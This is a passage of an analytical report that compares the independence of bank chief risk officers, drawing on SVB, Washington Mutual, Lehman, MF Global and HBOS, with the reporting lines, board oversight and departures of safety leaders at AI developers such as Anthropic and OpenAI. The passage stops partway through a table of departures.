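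### Silicon Valley Bank's empty post

The best-known vacancy was at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups and their investors. According to ThinkAdvisor, SVB began talks with its chief risk officer (CRO), Laura Izurieta, in early 2022 about her departure. She stepped down on 29 April and moved to an advisory role, where she helped look for her successor. Insurance Journal's *SVB's Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus in Fed Probe* (2023) reports that she left the company in October. The post stayed vacant until 27 December, when Kim Olson, a former CRO at the Japanese bank Sumitomo Mitsui, took over.

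Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had no chief risk officer for eight months before Olson took the job, according to the dates in SVB's filing of 3 March 2023. California's bank regulator closed the bank one week after the filing, when Olson had been in the job for 73 days.

The filing gave no reason for Izurieta's departure. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) states that managers removed her because of concerns about her experience and qualifications. It does not mention any warning from her that they wanted to silence. Supervisors had been criticising SVB's risk management since at least 2020, and *SVB and Lehman Brothers*, a comparison of the two failures by the consultancy Sodali, places her departure after their first rebukes. Her removal may therefore have been an attempt to fix the problem supervisors had found.

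A month after she stepped down, supervisors sent the bank a harsher assessment. In the letter, published as DFPI's *SVBFG and SVB Governance and Risk Management Target Supervisory Letter* (2023), they wrote that SVB's governance and risk management fell below their expectations and that the board had failed to oversee senior managers effectively. Treliant's *Silicon Valley Bank Review*, a consultancy's digest of the supervisory documents, quotes a further finding that the board's committees relied heavily on the chief executive to judge the CRO's performance. As the Basel Committee recommends, SVB's risk committee was responsible for hiring, evaluating and dismissing the CRO, Fortune (2023) reported from the company's filings. But the risk committee relied for its view of the CRO on an executive whom the CRO was supposed to challenge.

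It is hard to tell how much the vacancy contributed to SVB's collapse, because most of the danger predated the vacancy. The bank had a CRO throughout 2018 to 2021, when interest rates were low and its investments in securities grew from $23 billion to $125 billion. Much of that money went into long-term bonds that would lose value if rates rose. At the end of 2022, about 94 percent of the bank's deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so depositors had good reason to run at the first sign of trouble.

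But the bank also made serious mistakes in 2022. As interest rates rose, its managers bet that rates would soon fall and removed the hedges that protected the bank against further rises. Unrealised losses on its securities grew from about $1.6 billion at the end of 2021 to $17.7 billion a year later, more than the bank's equity of $15.5 billion. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, the summary of its review of the failure, adds that SVB changed the assumptions in its own risk measurements so that the risks looked smaller. A CRO should challenge such decisions. Rossi told ThinkAdvisor that without a CRO, people on the business side who favoured riskier investments might have had too much influence in the risk committee, whose members could not tell whether what they heard was right.

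The committee met 18 times in 2022, up from seven the year before. Rossi took this as a sign of panic. The directors may also have been trying to fill in for the missing officer or to answer the supervisors' complaints. The extra meetings were a poor substitute for an officer with a staff and the expertise to question the bond portfolio.

The vacancy probably made it harder to correct a position that was already dangerous. Even an excellent CRO appointed in May 2022 would have had to persuade managers to accept large losses, and an unqualified one might have changed nothing. The inspector general gives the removal one sentence in a long account that also blames rapid growth, an inexperienced board, concentrated deposits and a badly handled announcement. Supervisors were also slow, rating SVB's management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021 and issuing a formal finding on interest-rate risk only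 in November 2022. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* reports that an SVB director told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth.

### Warnings at four other firms

In four earlier failures, risk officers had complained about the risks their firms were taking, and executives had dismissed, moved or bypassed them. Each firm still had someone in the post when it collapsed.

Washington Mutual, a mortgage lender, is the largest US bank ever to fail. A Senate subcommittee investigated the bank and published a report in 2011. James Vanasek, who ran risk management until he retired at the end of 2005, told the subcommittee that he had tried to limit risky mortgages without consistent support from senior managers. His successor, Ronald Cathcart, testified that executives began to exclude him from important decisions as he brought them worse news. In February 2008 he told a director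 that he could no longer do his job. The chief executive dismissed him within weeks, and regulators seized the bank that September. The public learned two years later that Cathcart had lost influence well before his dismissal.

Madelyn Antoncic, the chief risk officer of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, opposed its build-up of risky investments that were hard to sell. In 2007 Lehman moved her to a job in government relations and gave her post to its chief financial officer, Christopher O'Meara. She stayed at the company, so a count of departures would not have included her. Lehman went bankrupt in September 2008. The bankruptcy court's examiner, Anton Valukas, reported in 2010 that Lehman had repeatedly exceeded its own risk limits and had left some of its riskiest investments out of its stress tests.

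MF Global was a brokerage that bet heavily on European government bonds under its chief executive, Jon Corzine. Its chief risk officer, Michael Roseman, questioned the size of the bets during 2010 and left early in 2011. His replacement, Michael Stockman, reported to the chief operating officer. Stockman told a subcommittee of the House of Representatives that he had at first found the bets acceptable but became more worried as conditions in Europe worsened. The firm went bankrupt in October 2011 with a position of about $6.3 billion in the bonds. A rule against vacancies would not have helped, because the firm had replaced Roseman promptly.

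The facts are more disputed at HBOS, a British bank that the government rescued in October 2008. Paul Moore, its head of regulatory risk, said that the chief executive dismissed him in late 2004 because he had warned about the bank's aggressive sales culture. HBOS denied this, and KPMG, the accounting firm it had hired to investigate, supported the bank. The largest losses later came from lending to companies, while Moore's best-known warnings were about pressure on staff to sell to ordinary customers. In 2013, a parliamentary commission on banking standards found that the central risk department had low status and that its successive heads had little experience of risk management and hoped for promotion elsewhere in the bank.

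| Firm | Had the risk officer given a warning? | What happened to the officer | Time until failure or rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Mutual | Yes, by his own account | Excluded from decisions, then dismissed in early 2008 | About 5 months |
| Lehman Brothers | Yes | Moved to another job in 2007 | About 1 year |
| MF Global | Yes | Left in early 2011 | Less than 1 year |
| HBOS | Yes, but the bank disputed the reason for his dismissal | Dismissed in late 2004 | Nearly 4 years |
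| SVB | None on the public record | Removed in April 2022, leaving the post empty for 8 months | About 10 months |

These events call for different remedies. Stronger protection against dismissal might have helped Cathcart, but it would not have made executives invite him to meetings. A deadline for filling vacancies would have applied only to SVB. At HBOS, the commission criticized the people the bank chose and the status it gave them, which would have mattered even if they had all served full terms.

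### Why failures cannot give a failure rate

Every bank on this list failed, so the list can't show how often a bank fails after losing its CRO. Far more banks have lost a CRO and had no trouble afterwards. Of the 50 banks in the 2018 survey, 16 had a CRO who had been in the job for about a year or less. No insured US bank failed in 2018, and the four that failed in 2019 were all small.

High turnover also makes it easy to find a departure before any disaster. If 32 percent of large banks change CRO each year, and every bank is equally likely to do so, about 54 percent will change CRO at least once in two years and about 79 percent in four. An investigator who looks back four years from a failure will therefore usually find a change of CRO, even if it had nothing to do with the failure. The long gap at HBOS is thus particularly weak evidence of a connection. A dismissal five months before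 a collapse is more suggestive, but short gaps also occur by chance.

The public record of risk officers' warnings has a similar bias. Legislators call risk officers to testify when a bank has failed, so the public hears from those whose warnings came true. It does not hear from CROs who predicted a collapse that never happened, or whose banks ignored good advice and got lucky. The official inquiries do not establish whether many or very few risk officers were sidelined in 2007 at banks that survived.

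A useful study would list every CRO departure at banks above a certain size over perhaps 20 years, record when each successor started, and follow the banks for several years. It would compare these banks with similar ones that kept their CROs over the same period, because a general crisis may raise both turnover and losses everywhere. Large banks fail so rarely that the study would probably also need other outcomes, such as large trading losses or formal orders from supervisors. It would also have to separate dismissals from retirements, which is difficult when companies publish only a polite statement.

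The individual cases still show how executives get around a risk officer. At Washington Mutual and Lehman, they did so without ever leaving the post vacant. People who design protections can learn from these cases even without knowing how common they are.

### Directors and auditors who leave

Researchers have studied departures more systematically among independent directors, who sit on a company's board but do not work for it. *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2017) compared US companies that had surprise departures, meaning those that ordinary retirement did not explain, with other companies. After a surprise departure, companies had worse profits and share returns. They were also more likely to correct their accounts, face shareholder lawsuits and suffer an extreme fall in their share price. Share prices fell when companies announced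 the departures, so investors already treated them as bad news.

The three economists then tested whether losing the director had caused the trouble by comparing resignations with deaths. A death also removes a director, but it has nothing to do with what the director expected to happen to the company. If the loss of a director did the damage, companies should have had similar problems after deaths. The evidence fitted the other explanation better, that directors leave because they can see trouble coming.

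This design avoids the main weakness of the bank cases, because it starts from departures and includes companies that did well afterwards. The finding supports the view that people with inside knowledge sometimes reveal it by leaving. But directors differ from CROs in ways that affect how well the finding applies to CROs. A director usually has another career and gives up little by resigning, while staying on the board of a company in scandal may damage the director's reputation. A CRO gives up a salary and perhaps unvested shares, so a CRO's voluntary resignation may be a stronger signal. On the other hand, a CRO's departure may reveal little about the bank's loans, because executives can push a CRO out for reasons unrelated to risk, such as a new chief executive's preference for a familiar colleague.

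External auditors are a useful comparison because researchers can often tell whether they resigned or the client dismissed them. Susan Shu's *Auditor Resignations*, published in 2000, examined why the largest US accounting firms resigned from clients. The firms were more likely to resign when a client's risk of being sued had increased, since the auditor might have to share the cost. They also resigned when a client had changed so much that it no longer suited a large firm, so some resignations were ordinary business decisions rather than warnings about the client.

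The reason a risk officer leaves matters at least as much as the departure itself. A count that combines resignations in protest with retirements and moves to better-paid jobs will make some departures look less informative than they are. Departures can be hard to classify by reason, as Izurieta's was. She left under a negotiated agreement, and the company announced no reason. Six months after the collapse, the public learned from the inspector general that managers had doubted her qualifications.

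### Departures that correct a problem

A bank may also replace its managers because it has finally recognised that they were doing badly. Palvia (2008), in *Management Turnover, Regulatory Oversight, and Performance*, studied this at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, using data on about 3,800 banks from 1986 to 1994. Almost all were small, with average assets of about $38 million. The managers were the three most senior officers at each bank, who did the work of a chief executive, a president and a head of lending, and none was a CRO in the modern sense.

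At least one of the three changed in 27 percent of the bank-years in the data. Palvia compared this turnover with the confidential ratings that examiners gave each bank's management, from 1 for the best to 5 for the worst. After adjusting for profits, bad loans, capital and other differences, he found that a rating one point worse raised the odds of a change by 17 percent. A downgrade in the past year raised them by another 27 percent. For a bank with an average chance of a change, a one-point downgrade would raise that chance from 27 to about 36 percent.

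The timing suggests that the examiners influenced these changes. When an examination led to a worse rating, managers were much more likely to leave in that year or the next than in the year before. If boards had already been acting on their own doubts, more of the departures should have come before the examination.

Palvia then tested whether these changes helped. He calculated how much of each bank's probability of turnover came from its ratings, and found that this number predicted higher profits later. A downgrade from 2 to 3 was associated with a return on assets 0.11 percentage points higher after one year and 0.17 points higher after two, when the average return was 0.64 percent. He concluded that supervisors improve banks by helping to force out poor managers.

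The test can't fully support that conclusion. Because the number depends only on ratings, a badly rated bank that kept all its managers gets the same number as one that replaced them. The result shows that banks with poor ratings later recovered by more than their finances would have predicted. New managers may have been the reason, but supervisors also order banks to raise capital, tighten lending and fix their controls, which could have produced the recovery without any departures. Banks that failed also dropped out of the data, though Palvia argued that few did so within a year.

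Large banks show a similar pattern with chief executives. *CEO turnover in large banks*, by Srivastav, Keasey and colleagues, compared banks in many countries and found that boards were more likely to force out a chief executive when the bank's own choices had created a high risk of extreme losses. Risk shared with the whole market mattered much less, except when its costs changed sharply. The boards seem to have been responding to bad decisions. In such cases, a forced departure indicates that the bank has been taking too much risk, but also that the board has noticed and is acting on it.

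When a bank announces a risk officer's removal, outsiders usually can't tell whether the officer gave too many warnings or missed too many problems, because bank ratings are confidential and companies rarely explain the decision. The next appointment can help show which it was. A bank that replaces a weak CRO with a better-qualified one, and gives the successor more staff and better access to the board, is probably correcting a mistake. SVB's managers may have had sound reasons for removing Izurieta, but they had no successor ready and ran the bank without a CRO for eight months while interest rates rose.

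## To whom safety heads report at AI developers

No leading AI developer seems to have published a rule requiring its safety head to report directly to the board, as the Basel Committee recommends for banks' chief risk officers. Anthropic and OpenAI have published the most about who decides whether to release a model. At both companies, executives decide, and people outside management can review the decision. The other large developers have published much less, so most questions about the independence of their safety heads have no public answer.

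### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's nearest equivalent to a CRO is its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who carries out the company's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under the version in force since 8 July 2026, the RSO approves decisions to develop or deploy models, proposes changes to the policy, and interprets it when its meaning is unclear. The RSO also checks major contracts against the policy, handles reports of violations, and monitors whether there are enough resources to carry out the policy.

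The power to approve deployments gives the RSO more authority than many bank CROs have. This authority is most visible in the handling of Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to assess the dangers of its models and explain whether the benefits justify them. Internal experts draft the report and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the RSO then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. They send the report, their decision and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors.

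The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO. If both must approve a release, the RSO can block it. But the policy also leaves open who appoints the RSO, sets their pay and can dismiss them. If the chief executive has these powers, they may be able to overcome a veto by replacing the RSO with someone who will approve the release.

In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, who took over from Sam McCandlish. Both are among the company's seven co-founders. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, the co-founders received 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters through a jointly owned company, according to its filing for the sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

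Like the invented co-founder in the first section, Kaplan is hard to fire and presumably has a great deal of money in the company. As chief science officer, he understands the models better than almost any outsider could, but he also helps lead the research that produces the models he has to judge. The arrangement gives the RSO authority and expertise but less independence.

The RSO also has weaker rules to enforce than before. Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, explains that the third version of the policy dropped this commitment and turned some stricter safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. The old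 commitment had an escape clause for that situation, and Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Still, an RSO who wanted to stop a release in 2025 could cite a published commitment, while today the RSO would more often have to win an argument about whether the risks outweigh the benefits.

### Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to make Anthropic's directors accountable to someone other than investors. Anthropic designed it to have five trustees who have no financial interest in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The Trust can elect and remove four of the seven directors. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the founders' votes control the election of the other three.

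*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four trustees as of October: the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Stubbs; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the Trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A trustee who hopes to work for the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, though Cuéllar's move does not show that he was lenient as a trustee. The parliamentary commission on HBOS had a similar concern about risk officers who hoped for promotion elsewhere in the bank.

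A vacant board seat can change who decides on a release. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post of 7 October 2026, loops (2026) noted that one of the Trust's four board seats was vacant and that the chief executive could break ties. If the Trust's three directors had opposed a release and the other three had supported it, the chief executive would have decided. This was before the company listed its shares, and loops expected the rules to change again.

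The agreement that governs the Trust is not public, so it is also unclear how easily others could overrule it. Anthropic has said since 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) argued that the company had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fortune (2026) described a paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but raised the same weakness. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded from the share-sale filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, a safety head could rely on the Trust in a dispute with one executive, but probably not in one with the founders and most of the staff.

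The Trust learns of ordinary release decisions after the chief executive and the RSO have made them. It and the board must approve a Risk Report only when the case for release depends heavily on a comparison with rivals, such as the argument that a dangerous model adds little risk because competitors already sell similar ones. This exception is sensible because a company can use that argument to justify almost any release.

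A revision on 29 April 2026 gave the Trust more influence over outside scrutiny. The Trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers, and the company must brief it regularly (Anthropic, 2026). The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company can withhold material from them only for legal reasons. They may publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information. A review is compulsory if the report covers a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and if the public version leaves out information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk.

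These reviews can expose a bad decision more easily than they can prevent one, because the chief executive and RSO make their decision before the board receives the report. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days, so the comments could arrive 37 days after the board received the report. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and Trust consider a report, and may later require this. That would help the directors, but a review would need to come even earlier to inform the original decision.

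The board now has a safety and risk committee too. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026, says the committee's members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust chose both. When Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment, its president, Daniela Amodei, pointed out that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. He has therefore at least worked in an industry where a regulator can block a product launch.

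The committee would be a natural place for the RSO to speak freely, because the chief executive sits on the full board and Daniela Amodei chairs it. But under the Responsible Scaling Policy, reports go to the whole board, and the RSO is not promised a private meeting with anyone. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring managers to leave the decision on a dangerous release to the board. As a simple remedy, Williams and Freund suggested requiring the board's approval before the company deploys any model above a certain level of capability.

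### OpenAI's safety staff and committees

OpenAI divides safety work among its safety teams, a group of senior staff, the chief executive and a committee of directors. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

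OpenAI set up the group with its first framework in December 2023 to prepare executives and directors for safety decisions. At that time the chief executive appointed its members for one-year terms, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. The group's leadership now rotates every year. Rotation can stop one person's blind spots from lasting and gives more people experience of the work, but the leader soon returns to another job in the company, perhaps under an executive whose launch they have just criticised. A year is also a short time to build authority. Even the CROs in the 2018 survey of large US banks had already served much longer on average.

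The Safety and Security Committee is more independent. OpenAI created it in May 2024 with Altman as one of the four directors leading it, so he helped oversee his own decisions (OpenAI, 2024). He had left the committee by September, when Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair (*Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*).

In October 2025 OpenAI signed an agreement with California's attorney general as part of a restructuring that left the non-profit OpenAI Foundation in control of the business. Stokel-Walker reports that the agreement lets the committee halt a model's release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Few bank CROs have a formal power like this. Anthropic has published no comparable power for its Trust, which would have to act through the directors it elects.

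Kolter sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but not on the commercial company's. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who was one of Anthropic's first trustees, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote. The Foundation said his judgement would strengthen the committee's work. But many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, and Bret Taylor chairs both. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for directors in that position not to be dazzled by the prospect of profits.

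The committee can use its power well only if it hears about problems in time, and OpenAI's safety staff are the people most likely to find them. In July 2026 Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* adds that Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while the company looked for a permanent one.

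*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's reply that the team still existed. Both accounts could be partly right if OpenAI had reassigned people and duties but kept the team's name. A safety head's independence depends on who controls those people, so the continued use of a team's name is weak evidence of independence.

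The new reporting line also affects the computing budget. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that new monitoring of OpenAI's models had a computing overhead of about 20 percent. Safety teams and researchers compete for the same chips. An executive responsible for both can settle such disputes quickly, but will also have fewer chips for research when more go to monitoring.

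On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure site inside the company. The programme has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. People working inside a company can discover problems sooner than reviewers who receive a finished report, so this arrangement could complement the reviews that Anthropic's Trust can request.

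### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, the plan for dealing with a dangerous capability goes to bodies such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council. In a post that April, Google DeepMind said that Shane Legg, a co-founder and its chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, then senior director of responsibility, chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. Councils bring several kinds of expertise to a decision, but they make it harder to tell who is responsible for it. The framework does not guarantee either council a route to the directors of Alphabet, the parent company.

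Microsoft has a chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, whose office sets rules for the whole company. Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, also from February 2025, the executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, decide whether to deploy a high-risk model. The framework is subject to the company's ordinary internal audit and board oversight. Microsoft therefore has the third line of defence that Schuett found missing at the smaller AI laboratories, though how closely its auditors examine decisions about models is not public.

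Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 leaves the decision to senior leaders after a review by people from several disciplines, and does not create a safety head with a separate reporting line. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 planned to make named "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers. That would help people know whom to contact about a problem, but a risk owner may also be the person who builds the product.

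DeepSeek was one of 17 Chinese companies that signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. The commitments included setting up teams to manage AI risks. DeepSeek does not appear to have published who leads its team or whom that person reports to.

The table applies the six questions about independence to the most relevant post at each developer. "Unknown" means the company documents described above do not answer the question. A company may have a good answer in its private contracts and charters.

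| Developer and post | Who appoints and removes? | Reports to | Who sets pay? | Information | Staff and budget | Can reach the board alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSO | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Sees Risk Reports and internal criticism of them | Oversees resources for the policy; own staff unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI, head of safety systems | Unknown | Vice-president of research and safety | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
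| Google DeepMind, leaders of the safety councils | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | See response plans for dangerous capabilities | Unknown | Unknown |
| Microsoft, chief responsible AI officer | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Has an office; budget unknown | Unknown |
| Meta, no single post identified | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| xAI, risk owners | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
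| DeepSeek, no single post identified | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Banks also keep some of these matters private, but their supervisors can demand the information. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that outsiders can hardly judge how well an AI company governs itself if it has to publish so little.

### Whether safety staff should work inside research

OpenAI's case for putting safety under research, as Chen wrote, is that the change would give safety work an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. This argument is serious because a company has already chosen its training data and methods by the week of a launch, and fixing a deep flaw then may mean retraining the model. A researcher who sees the problem months earlier may be able to prevent it with less work. Separate safety teams can also become isolated, with colleagues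 telling them little and treating their objections as obstacles.

Critics reply that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay a launch, because its manager also has to deliver the model. Even without suppressing a bad result, the manager can ask for one more test, question the method, or decide that the problem is too uncertain to take to the chief executive. The risk staff who deferred to JPMorgan's traders were in a similar position.

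The release of Astra is the best public test of the merged organisation so far, because it came within weeks of the reorganisation. OpenAI delayed Astra while it strengthened the safeguards and later held back the next version, so the merged organisation could slow down. This is some evidence that safety staff can win some arguments over releases, which the most pessimistic critics might not have expected.

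But the critics worry most about cases where executives want to launch and safety staff object, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra was one. The executives had other reasons for caution, including the recent break-in at Hugging Face. David Robinson's later complaint about rushed launches suggests that the pressure to launch quickly continued.

The invented release decision from the first section can show how often a separate safety team would have to win a delay to do as well as safety staff inside research. In that example, releasing the model at once had an expected loss of $525 million for everyone together, while waiting cost $200 million. Suppose that safety staff inside research make the model safer during development and halve the chance of disaster from 5 to 2.5 percent, but can never delay a launch. The expected loss is then about $263 million. Suppose instead that a separate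 safety team has no effect on development but sometimes wins a delay. It would have to win a delay about 81 percent of the time to do equally well. If the staff inside research reduced the chance of disaster only from 5 to 4 percent, the separate team would need to win a delay only about 32 percent of the time.

Nobody knows the real figures for any developer. But the example suggests that integration is better than its critics often allow, because a team that can only object at the end has to win often to make up for what it missed earlier. Integration is still not enough, because even at 2.5 percent the expected loss from releasing is larger than the loss from waiting, so somebody needs the power to delay.

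A company can have both, because shaping a model and judging it are different jobs. Under the three lines of defence model, safety researchers would belong to the first line and a smaller risk team under another executive to the second. OpenAI could argue that its Safety Advisory Group and board committee already do the checking, but the group consists of company leaders, the committee consists of part-time directors, and both depend on evidence from people who report to the head of research and safety. OpenAI could fix much of this without moving the safety researchers back out of research if it gave an official outside research a few good testers and the right to take results directly to Kolter's committee.

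### Proposals for risk officers, risk committees and auditors

Jonas Schuett and his colleagues have proposed such posts for several years. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler, Anderljung and colleagues sent a survey to 92 experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society. The 51 who replied rated 50 practices that laboratories might adopt, including a chief risk officer, a risk committee of the board, and an internal audit team that reports to the board and is independent of senior managers. On average, they agreed with each of the 50. Support was highest, at 98 percent, for practices such as risk assessments before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities and third-party audits.

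The survey is a useful record of opinion in 2023, but it can't show that a chief risk officer would make an AI developer safer. Respondents could easily agree with all 50 practices because they did not have to choose between them or pay for them. People who were already worried about AI may also have been more likely to reply. The bank studies are better evidence that a strong risk officer helps, even though they come from another industry.

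In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett argued in more detail for one of these posts. He wrote that internal auditors could find weaknesses in how a developer handles risk, give the board a more accurate picture than managers do, and offer worried employees somewhere to go. He also recognised that an audit team costs money, can slow a company down, and may come to share the views of the people it audits. Internal auditors would be especially useful to the directors on OpenAI's and Anthropic's committees, who work part-time and otherwise have to take much of what they hear on trust.

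Since 2023, the largest developers have made the most progress in setting up board committees. OpenAI and Anthropic each have one that deals with safety, but neither has announced a chief risk officer (CRO) who is responsible for the dangers of its models and has no part in building them. US banks did roughly the reverse. Nearly every large bank had a CRO by 2007, but many had risk committees that seldom met.

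### What the EU code asks

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to the banking model than any developer's own framework does. Its July 2025 chapter on safety and security asks companies to define four kinds of responsibility for severe risks and suggests who should have each.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who the code suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
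| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risks, such as heads of research and product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking their work | An executive such as a CRO, who must not also run research or product development |
| Assurance | Telling the board or an independent body whether the system works | A head of internal audit or similar person, with outside help where appropriate |

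The third row bears on the argument about integration. Under the code, heads of research should own the risks their work creates, which supports OpenAI's view that safety belongs in research. But a different executive should check their work. Glaese runs both research and safety, so she could not fill the checking role in the form the code suggests. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, would probably have the same difficulty.

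Neither company has necessarily broken the code. Following these suggestions is the simplest way to satisfy this part of it, but a company may divide the work differently if it can justify the result to the European Commission's AI Office. Either company may also have given the checking role to somebody else. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal duties, so the Responsible Scaling Policy does not have to describe everyone with a formal responsibility.

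The code also covers some of the six questions in the table above. Under the code, companies should give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, computing power and access to information, and should make the staff who assess risks independent enough to discourage reckless decisions. The code is less specific about appointment, dismissal and pay, so a developer could follow it closely and still let the chief executive dismiss the risk officer.

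OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's whole code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the AI Act, but it has to show that it does in some other way.

### How independent raters score the developers

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates how developers manage risk, including whether they have an executive risk officer, a board committee that oversees risk, and an internal audit function. In its July 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored highest at 35 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33, Meta at 22, Google DeepMind at 20 and xAI at 18. SaferAI called all of these scores weak. In the same month the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published its AI Safety Index, a broader set of grades covering governance, research and current harms. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI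 a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta and xAI Ds, and DeepSeek an F.

These scores predate OpenAI's reorganisation, the committee's power to halt releases and the Trust's power over external reviews, so they are a poor guide to how the companies rank now. Both rating organisations also rely mainly on what companies publish or choose to tell them. A developer that protects its safety head well but discloses little could score badly, and a developer could raise its score by publishing an organisation chart that its executives ignore. JPMorgan's high score on the Risk Management Index was misleading in a similar way. The ratings are more useful for finding missing safeguards than for ranking companies. By mid-2025, even the highest-scoring developer had not shown SaferAI most of what it was looking for.

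## Departures of safety leaders from AI developers

OpenAI has publicly lost or reassigned more safety leaders than any other large AI developer. Since May 2024, both people who ran its safety systems work have left the company, and at least eleven leaders of narrower safety teams have left or changed jobs. Over the same period, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Officer once and lost the head of a research team, and xAI lost the co-founder who led its research and safety work. No similar departures from Google DeepMind, Meta or Microsoft seem to have become public. Few of the leaders who left OpenAI blamed its approach to safety, and several left for reasons that are not public.

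### The record since 2024

The first table covers people who led a developer's whole safety function, or the closest equivalent at the company. OpenAI's head of safety systems fits only loosely, because other teams handled catastrophic risks and the control of future models. Tenures are based on public announcements and could be off by a month or two.

| Left post | Person and post | Time in post | Kind of exit | Person's reason | Company's reason | Next employer | Permanent successor |
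|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Sam McCandlish, RSO, Anthropic | About 13 months | Reassignment | None known | None known | Stayed at Anthropic | At once |
| Nov 2024 | Lilian Weng, head of safety systems, OpenAI | 11 to 20 months | Resignation | Wanted to try something new | None known | Thinking Machines Lab | By the end of 2024 |
| Feb 2026 | Jimmy Ba, head of research and safety, xAI | Unknown | Resignation | Wanted to rethink "the big picture" | Elon Musk put some exits that month down to a reorganisation | Unknown | Unknown |
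| Jul 2026 | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, OpenAI | 20 to 24 months | Left during a reorganisation | None known | Closer integration of safety and research | Unknown | Interim head at once, no permanent one announced |

The second table covers leaders of single teams. All of them worked at OpenAI except Mrinank Sharma (Anthropic) and Norman Mu (xAI).

| Left post | Person and post | Time in post | Kind of exit | Person's reason | Company's reason | Next employer | Permanent successor |
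|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, co-lead of Superalignment | 10 months | Resignation, post abolished | Disagreed about priorities | Sam Altman agreed that there was more to do | Anthropic | None |
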